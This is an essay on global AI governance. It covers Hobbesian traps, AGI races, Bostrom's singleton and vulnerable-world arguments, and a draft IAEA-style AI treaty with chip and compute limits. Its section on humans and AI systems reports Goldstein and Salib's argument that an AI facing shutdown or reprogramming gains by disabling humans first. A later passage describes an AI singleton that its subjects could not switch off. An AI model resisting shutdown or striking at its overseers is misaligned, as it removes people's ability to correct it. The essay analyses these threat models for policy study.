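# A Global Authority over AI: Singletons, International Agencies and a Single AGI Project

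## How mutual fear leads to conflict, and what a common authority changes

A global authority over artificial intelligence would be a single body with power over every state and company that builds the most advanced systems. Some people want an international agency that inspects AI developers much as the nuclear inspectorate inspects reactors. Others want a single international project that alone may build the most capable AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. These ideas rest on the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century argument that people with no common ruler attack each other out of fear, and that a ruler strong enough to protect and punish everyone takes the fear away.

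In the case of AI, the fear is of systems that nobody has finished building. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that superintelligence might follow soon after AGI because AI systems that can do AI research help to build better systems, which then do the research even better. Whoever built superintelligence first might hold a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to dominate every rival. Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible, but rivals have reason to be afraid if they even suspect that it is.

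### Hobbes, Schelling and the name of the trap

Hobbes argues in *The Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or in league with others. Strength alone therefore keeps nobody safe. When two people want something that only one can have, they become enemies, and each has reason to distrust the other. Hobbes calls this distrust "diffidence" and the sensible response to it "anticipation", which means mastering everyone within reach, by force or trickery, until nobody else has enough power to do harm. Even people who would gladly live within modest bounds must expand to survive, because a few others enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires.

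Hobbes gives his remedy in chapter 17. He argues that promises to keep the peace don't protect anyone, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A small alliance can be beaten by a slightly larger one, and an alliance for a single war falls apart once the enemy has gone. So everyone must hand over their power to one person or assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. Hobbes calls the result the Leviathan. It can arise by agreement or by conquest. It defends its subjects against foreigners and one another, and makes them keep their promises through fear of punishment.

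The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its modern form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for the RAND Corporation, and again in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and each further layer of suspicion seems to add to the motive for shooting first.

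When Schelling modelled the problem as a game between two calculating players, the spiral of fear disappeared. He gave each player a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking for no good reason, such as irrationality or accident. The payoffs were 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for its victim and 0 if both attacked. With a 20 per cent chance of senseless attack on each side, both players still chose to hold back. With 80 per cent on one side and 20 on the other, both chose to attack, the steadier player in self-defence and the other because he expected that. The risk of attack therefore either stays at the level set by senseless attacks or jumps to certainty. It builds up gradually only if the players are nervous rather than calculating, so that fear itself makes them more likely to attack.

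The more recent term "Hobbesian trap" means a situation in which two sides that would both prefer peace attack or race because each fears the other will do so first. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, use it interchangeably with "Schelling's dilemma". In their version, the spiral returns among rational players because each leader knows his own cost of aggression but can only guess at the other's. A few leaders have costs so low that they attack whatever the other side does. Slightly less aggressive leaders attack because they fear facing one of those few, which gives slightly more cautious leaders a reason to attack too, and so on.

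Suppose that leaders' costs of attacking are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and that a lone attacker gains 1, so that one leader in ten is a true hawk. Baliga and Sjöström's formula then implies that about 17 per cent of leaders attack if the victim of a surprise attack loses 5, half attack if the victim loses 9, and all attack if the victim loses more than 10. The share of leaders who attack rises only because the victim's loss does, since the share of true hawks is the same in all three cases.

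### A worked example

Numbers also make the remedies easier to compare. In this example, each of two sides either holds back or strikes, and the table gives what one side receives.

| | The other side holds | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 10 | −20 |
| **Strike** | 8 | −5 |

Let p be the chance that the other side strikes. Holding is then worth 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, and striking is worth 8(1 − p) − 5p, or 8 − 13p. Holding is better only when p is below 2/17, about 12 per cent. Both sides like peace best, yet a sensible player who sees a one-in-eight chance of attack will strike, because striking a peaceful neighbour loses 2 points (8 instead of 10), while trusting an attacker loses 15 (−20 instead of −5). Schelling's general rule for when to attack compares the same two amounts.

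An authority over both sides can change this calculation. If it is an inspectorate, it does so by lowering p, each side's suspicion that the other is preparing an attack. At a suspicion of 20 per cent, striking is worth 5.4 and holding only 4. If inspectors can show each side that the other is not preparing an attack (for AI, mostly by keeping track of chips), and the suspicion falls to 5 per cent, holding becomes the better choice without anyone having to make threats, at 8.5 against 7.35 for striking.

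But inspection can backfire. Baliga and Sjöström model a small country facing a major power that may fear its weapons or want its resources. A fearful power attacks if inspectors find weapons, and a greedy one attacks if they find none. A small country that doesn't reveal whether it has weapons can sometimes deter both.

Punishment makes striking less attractive. Let q be the chance that the authority punishes a striker and F the size of the penalty, so a striker expects to lose qF. Once qF exceeds 15, holding is best at every p, even for a side that is certain the other will strike. An authority that punishes half of all strikers needs a penalty above 30, and one that punishes a tenth of them needs a penalty above 150. The authority must also still be able to punish the striker after the strike, and a decisive lead would put that in doubt.

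Protection reduces the victim's loss. If the authority's defences cut it from −20 to −5, holding is worth 10 − 15p and beats striking whenever p is below 1, even without punishment. Rivals can also protect each other without an authority. Schelling advised a player to improve the enemy's warning system, at his own expense if possible, because an enemy who knows that a surprise attack on him would fail has no need to strike first to prevent one.

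All this assumes that a lone striker does worse than a side at peace. If the lone striker's gain rises from 8 to 12, striking is worth 12 − 17p, which is more than the 10 − 30p from holding at every p, including zero. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides strike and get −5, though both could have had 10. Perfect inspection does not help by itself, because a side that knows the other will hold still prefers to strike. Protection alone also fails. Punishment still works if the expected penalty, qF, exceeds 15, or 2 if the authority also protects the victim. Whether a proposal needs the power to punish therefore depends on whether the parties would strike out of fear or for gain.

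The remaining option is to leave only one player. Under a monopoly nobody has a rival to fear, and p drops out of the calculation. People may then start to fear the monopolist, and the calculation includes no restraint on what the monopolist does.

### Laboratories and states racing to AGI

For two laboratories or two states, holding means developing AI carefully, at a pace both can accept. Striking means racing ahead with little safety work or, between states, sabotaging or bombing the other's programme. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race: a country may lose it, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI.

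The risk of losing control affects which game the racers are playing. If a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably escape everyone's control, winning the race is worth much less than it seems, and good information about the risk could weaken the incentive to race. If the racers believe that the winner will dominate the world and keep control of the AI, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They can go on believing this despite considerable evidence that the AI is unsafe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

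Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state falling behind in AI would go to war. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that saw its rival's AI capabilities grow explosively could take a similar gamble. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic and attributes a significant risk of pre-emptive war mainly to commitment problems, meaning the difficulty of making a bargain that the stronger side will still keep later.

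It is also unclear whether the United States and China are racing at all. Many Americans say they are. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think such claims go beyond the evidence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were determined to win a race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to actors associated with the United States.

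This evidence has an obvious gap, since a secret Chinese programme would leave few public traces. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But p in the worked example is a belief. If Americans are convinced that China is racing, America will race, and then China has good reason to join in. Rendall and colleagues worry about this sequence, in which a false story about a race could become true.

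### Humans and AI systems

The same fear could arise between people and machines. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with human ones. He argues that because war destroys things, there is normally some bargain that both sides would prefer. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of what the two sides want, each expects 0.4 of the whole from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. Bargains fail when the sides disagree about who would win, or when they cannot trust each other to keep the deal.

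Goldstein thinks both failures are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and keep growing. Humans who expect an AI to be far stronger next year cannot count on it to honour this year's terms, so they have a motive to strike now. The AI can foresee that and strike first. An off-switch is hard to bargain over because an AI that accepts one gives up power, which is what the two sides are disputing.

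Rendall and colleagues describe a trap, in which both sides might have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think the position is a prisoner's dilemma, which is worse because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Under present law an AI system is property. Its owner gains by switching it off or reprogramming it if its goals differ from the owner's, and the police and courts will back the owner. An AI that can work this out gains by disabling the humans first. Threats of punishment add little, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has little left to lose (F in the worked example is close to zero).

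Salib and Goldstein propose trade as the remedy. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, so that both sides profit from a long run of small exchanges that a war would end. In the worked example, suppose trade raises the value of mutual peace from 10 to 15. With the lone striker's gain at 12, this turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a trap, and holding is better when p is below one in six.

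An authority still has to enforce the contracts, and the courts and police belong to one of the two parties. Salib and Goldstein concede that no court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the destroyed side could not sue. They also limit their argument to moderately powerful AI. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might have nothing to fear from an attack, and Hobbes's premise that the weakest can kill the strongest would no longer hold.

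### From persons to states

Most proposals for a global AI authority would place it over states, but Hobbes did not extend his argument for a common authority to them. He wrote that kings stand in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing at one another and spies in their neighbours' lands, and he called this a posture of war. But he thought kings also protect their subjects' industry by keeping up their guard, so the misery of individuals without a government does not follow. The loss of −20 in the worked example may be too large for a state, since a kingdom that misjudged its neighbour often lost a province but survived. If the loss is only −5, holding is better at any p below 1.

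In international relations, "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Hedley Bull, a theorist in the field, criticised the "domestic analogy" in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). This is the inference that states need a common government because individuals do. He argued that states are harder to destroy than people. They are also less equal, which allows great powers to impose some order. And they already follow rules without a ruler, exchanging ambassadors, keeping many of their treaties and combining against a neighbour that grows too strong.

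The reply is that weapons have eroded this difference. A country that missiles can destroy in an afternoon is about as vulnerable as a person, and Bull himself accepted that nuclear weapons made it reasonable to ask whether the difference still held. AI would make states more vulnerable still if it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile shield, because either would remove the threat of retaliation that now protects nuclear states. Rendall and colleagues report these fears and also the doubts of the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

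Even if the fears are right, they answer only half of Bull's criticism. They show that a state could lose everything through a misjudgement and so can tolerate less suspicion, but not that only a common ruler can keep suspicion low. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, when states that would attack regardless of what others do are rare enough, exchanging non-binding messages beforehand can make peace almost certain without a common authority. However, their proof requires the gain from being the only one to attack to be small, and a decisive lead in AI would be a very large gain.

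## Bostrom's case for a singleton and for stronger global policing

Nick Bostrom thinks a ruler above all states will probably appear eventually, and that new technology may give the world a strong reason to want one. Hobbes, by contrast, thought that kings could manage without a ruler above them. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the agency at the top of a singleton two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

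A singleton need only protect itself and stay in control, whereas Hobbes's sovereign exists to protect its subjects. A world dictatorship can therefore be a singleton, as can a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. Bostrom even includes a moral code that enforces itself. If followers of the code must favour one another and can tell who is keeping it, outsiders gain by joining once enough people have.

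All these forms can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain by acting together but each has a reason not to. A singleton could end arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. It could stop rival colonists from using up the resources of space in a rush to claim them, an outcome the economist Robin Hanson has modelled. It could also keep one state or clique from using a technological breakthrough to harm or impoverish everyone else, and steer humanity away from evolutionary paths that competition rewards but that have terrible results.

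Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a claim he calls the "singleton hypothesis". He points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. Better surveillance, lie detection and AI could continue the trend, though cryptography could hold it back. The trend is weak evidence for the last step to a singleton. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Small groups have also often merged for protection against an outside enemy, which a world state would not have.

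### Consent, shared values or a decisive lead

A singleton could form by consent. Support might grow slowly as coordination problems became more obvious, or quickly after a catastrophe. Bostrom observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Neither came close to being a singleton, so even a world war may not be enough to make states give up their arms.

Values could also converge if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic goals. Bostrom would count the shared values, together with the people who held them, as the agency. Convergence would remove most reasons to fight, although each side would still have to know that the other shared its goals.

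A singleton could also form if one state or company gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and used it to stop everyone else from catching up. This route is the most dangerous because it needs nobody's agreement. A state that expects its rival to become a singleton has a reason to get there first or to attack before that happens. The advantage of becoming the singleton may also be large enough to turn the trap into a prisoner's dilemma. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force is risky while others have significant power, but that trying to prevent one can be risky too. He also suggests that a singleton formed before any such breakthrough could share the benefits more fairly. These points favour forming a singleton by consent, especially before a breakthrough.

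### The urn of inventions

Fourteen years later, Bostrom gave a more detailed reason for wanting a global authority. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it. It has not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

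Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but other scientists would have found the secret and people would have hidden some of the materials. Sooner or later, he argues, extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

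The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom describes that condition by three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, even ones that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
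- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Bostrom calculates that 15 per cent is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

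### Which vulnerability is a Hobbesian trap?

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could devastate civilisation into four types.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Why devastation follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Type-1** | "Easy nukes": anyone can build a bomb that destroys a city | A few people want mass destruction, whatever it costs them |
| **Type-2a** | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first survives | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage |
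| **Type-2b** | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage |
| **Type-0** | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | Well-coordinated people take a risk they have misjudged |

Only Type-2a has the form of the Hobbesian trap. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, one explosion could destroy many missiles, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Neither superpower could have counted on being able to retaliate, and mutual fear could have set off a war that neither wanted. By contrast, a terrorist with an easy nuke isn't acting out of fear of his victims, and a driver burns petrol for convenience, whether or not other people drive.

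Type-2a is wider than the trap, since it also covers a world in which nuclear conquest benefits the conqueror. Bostrom adds in a note that a race to superintelligence could be a real case of Type-2a, in which the devastating act would be launching an AI that puts everyone at risk rather than carrying out an attack. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

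Bostrom considers four responses to a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively and governing states far more effectively. He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and disastrous in itself, but favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Changing motives would do little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation. A calculation gives similar figures. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by 0.3 of a power of ten, out of a range of six, which lowers the chance of devastation by about 5 percentage points. With a range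 of three powers of ten, the chance falls by about 10 points. Changing motives could do much more against Type-2a vulnerabilities, because only a few governments matter. The possibility of a safe first strike would be far less frightening between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Bostrom's main answer to Type-2a is global governance. An effective authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, which would reduce their suspicion of one another. It could also keep its own arsenal to punish any state that rearmed. Bostrom says that effective global governance makes the solution trivial, but this assumes that nuclear powers would accept such an authority, and getting them to do so would be difficult. He also says that one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough for this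 purpose, but that would bring back the race for a decisive lead.

Domestic surveillance might make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states relied on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Surveillance could help verify arms treaties, but he thinks it at least as plausible that surveillance would add to the danger if there were no reliable way to settle international disputes.

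### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's answer to Type-1 vulnerabilities is surveillance. Threats of punishment don't work on people willing to die, so the police must catch them before they act. He supposes that more than one person in a million might belong to this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual". That would have been at least 7,700 people in 2019.

Bostrom's illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station". A "freedom officer" there can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and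 software and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

He says that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether this is right depends on how one measures GDP. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about US$1.08 trillion. That is 1.2 per cent of that year's world GDP at market exchange rates (about US$88 trillion), or 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (about US$135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Market rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of the freedom officers. The world could afford it by either measure, since it spends over 2 per cent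 of GDP on its armed forces.

False alarms could be a more serious problem. If one person in a million is a plotter and the software flags one innocent person in 10,000, it flags about a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom expects that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing innocent people at that ratio.

Bostrom concludes that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to weigh against others. He doesn't judge whether they would be desirable overall, and he doesn't recommend building the Panopticon.

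### A tyranny with no neighbours

The case against a global authority is that it could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Bostrom sets out much of this objection himself. When a single state goes bad, rivals may overtake it or invade, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and the example of happier countries may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might also suppress every internal challenge and so last forever. This would be lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse. The Cato Institute similarly argues that people under a world government could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating.

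The economist Bryan Caplan develops the objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). The worst regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler's ended in military defeat, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China became less repressive after Mao. In extracts from the chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it. While free countries exist, it must expose those successors to outside ideas or fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the main technological one. AI could be such a technology, since software could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's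 death without ageing or changing its goals.

Caplan estimated, admittedly with some guesswork, a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, such a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competitors, internal resistance and social change. These are hard tasks, but a global authority would make the first easier, because a would-be tyrant could take over one institution instead of conquering many countries.

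The risk of tyranny also reveals a problem with Bostrom's threshold. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed 15 per cent of people, but it might never recover from a locked-in tyranny. An authority that prevented devastation could still be a mistake if it even slightly raised the risk of permanent tyranny.

### Doubts about the urn

Some critics question the danger that the authority is supposed to prevent. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage over time. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Hanson also cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and doubts that anyone can weigh extreme scenarios that favour more government against equally extreme ones that favour less. His evidence concerns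 Type-1, not the fear between great powers, and is weak evidence about technologies that nobody has discovered. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that dangerous weapons usually come from people who understand nature well enough to search for them, so the fact that none has appeared by chance is little comfort.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn treats invention as essentially random. He would map the "tech tree", or how technologies depend on one another, so that people can identify the black balls in advance and avoid them. Bostrom partly anticipates this by suggesting that balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or strings that pull other balls out with them. A good map would help people avoid black balls, but it would also help the apocalyptic residual find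 them. Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to want the world destroyed, so a repressive authority would create some of the people it was meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so this hypothesis still needs testing.

Another argument favours keeping liberal institutions and fast, open research. Vaccines and better protective equipment could defeat an engineered plague without anyone wearing a freedom tag, and the more people are free to look for such antidotes, the sooner they may find them. A world state might suppress useful inventions that threatened its rulers and develop dangerous ones that kept them in power. A government with the power to solve a problem also may not use it. Many states subsidise fossil fuels, for example, when they could tax them. The argument is strongest where an antidote exists and arrives in time. It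 is much weaker for a safe first strike or a race to superintelligence, where faster research could itself make the rivals afraid.

### Internal diversity, narrow powers and timing

Bostrom has several replies to the fear that a singleton would be tyrannical. One is that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, which could provide some of the correction that outside societies otherwise would. But this variety would last only as long as the singleton allowed it. Any society strong enough to correct the singleton would also be strong enough to threaten it, and a singleton can by definition prevent such threats.

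He also points out that his argument supports only narrow powers. The police would need to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and the global authority would need to settle only those disputes that could devastate civilisation. Neither would have to run the economy or enforce a way of life. This limits the authority's mandate but not the uses of its surveillance equipment, since a camera that can spot someone building a bomb can also spot someone planning a protest.

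Bostrom's reply about timing is more persuasive. During the Cold War everyone knew about the nuclear danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A Panopticon would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and keeping it on standby, though he concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of tyranny ready to be switched on. To reduce that risk, the system could require permission from several independent parties before it operated, and could show each official only the information he needed. A careful project begun in calm times might even lower the risk of tyranny, if it prevented a worse project begun in a panic.

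Nielsen hopes for a similar system, with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while stopping catastrophes, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He is encouraged that most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight or competition, because this leaves obvious improvements to try, but he has no design yet. Independent parties would restrain a global authority only if it could not replace them or make them obey, which is hard to guarantee under a singleton.

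Better government does not remove the problem either. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries that a world government could be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. If it were told to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents happy in the meantime, it might stop any rival from rising while humanity dwindled comfortably to extinction.

### When the sovereign is an AI

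Bostrom imagines that the ruler could be a machine, a friendly superintelligence that people would hardly notice in daily life. It would enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave everything else to people. It need not be rigid, unimaginative or greedy for power, as large human bureaucracies often are. No state could attack another against the superintelligence's will, so human rivals would have no reason to strike first.

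The outcome under a machine ruler would depend on its goals. Hobbes thought a monarch had reason to look after his subjects because his wealth and strength came from theirs. Bostrom points out that robot workers and an AI police force could free even a human ruler from this dependence, though a ruler so rich and secure would also have less to gain from mass killing. A machine ruler might not need people for anything. It would end the rivalry between states whatever its goals, but if they were unacceptable, it would do so by subduing everyone.

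An AI sovereign also could not be a neutral judge between humans and AI systems, as Hobbes's sovereign is supposed to be between quarrelling subjects. Salib and Goldstein worried that the human side would control the courts, but under an AI sovereign, an AI would control them. Until the AI took power, it and the people who doubted its goals would each have reason to attack first. If people wrongly trusted it, they could not correct the mistake, because a singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy, including an attempt by its own subjects to switch it off.

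## An international AI agency with powers of inspection

An inspectorate would be a far weaker authority than a singleton. Governments would stay in charge of their own countries, and inspectors would tell each of them what the others were doing. Most proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not secretly use their nuclear reactors to make bombs.

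### What the nuclear inspectorate does

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, a member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check that the amounts add up. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30, so it should hold 110. If inspectors find only 102, the missing 8 kilograms are about as much as the agency thinks a country needs for a first bomb. Between visits the agency relies on more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under an additional agreement drafted in 1997, inspectors can also look for material that a country never declared.

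When a country cheats or turns inspectors away, the agency's board can refer it to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can impose sanctions or authorise force. In the early 1990s intelligence suggested that North Korea had made undeclared plutonium, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of UN sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and also built bombs, although there would probably be more nuclear states without the treaty.

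The treaty also exempts five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, from compulsory inspection. An AI agency could not do the same, because companies in those two countries build most of the world's leading AI.

### From OpenAI's proposal to a draft treaty

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the release of dangerous systems. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said a month later that he favoured the idea.

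Altman asked for less when he briefed the Security Council in September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, still look to older treaties. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

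The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their treaty would halt its development, possibly for decades. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. Other powerful states might join later. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections, keep a register of chips and propose changes to the treaty's limits. Either the United States or China could veto this body's decisions.

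The treaty would limit training compute, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent computing power in other chips, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners of larger clusters would have to register them within 120 days and let inspectors check what the chips were used for.

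| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No permission needed | Up to two weeks |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Ban | About four years or more |
| **Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model** | Ban | About five months or more |

In the monitored range, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the training run in writing. The developer would have to show the technical body all its code and data, and could use only techniques from an approved list.

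### How the chip limit supports the training limits

The times in the table assume that each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed. Sixteen chips then do 8 × 10¹⁵ a second, so 10²² operations take about two weeks and 10²⁴ take about four years. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and get about one week and two years.

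Inspectors can therefore leave small clusters alone. Their owners could train models in the monitored range, but they would need years to train one large enough to break the ban. Nobody would spend four years on a training run today, because rivals would overtake it long before it finished. Under a successful halt there would be no such rivals, so someone willing to wait might try it. The draft provides some safety margin by setting the ban's threshold below the level at which its authors expect danger from current methods. Companies had already trained 50 to 100 models above the ban's threshold by mid-2025.

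The chip threshold matches the training limit less closely for those existing models. Anyone can download many of them, and 16 unmonitored chips could give one enough further training to break the 10²³ limit in about five months. Cheats could also pool their chips, and ten clusters of 16 working together would reach 10²⁴ in under five months. To prevent this, the draft counts chips with fast connections between them as a single cluster, and it restricts research into training across scattered sites.

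### Can inspectors see enough?

Very few companies can make advanced chips, which helps inspectors. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site. China's chip industry is growing, so inspectors would need to watch Chinese factories as well.

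Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A limit of 16 chips is far below what a foreign power could reliably detect. Enforcing it relies on sales records, local police and whistleblowers, which would work better against a company hiding chips from its government than against a government hiding its own.

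Some experts, such as Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, think such an agency could not work. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he argues that verification is practically impossible because advanced projects may be secret and AI has so many users and spreads so fast. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could track AI software, but weaker objections to tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras without any new technology.

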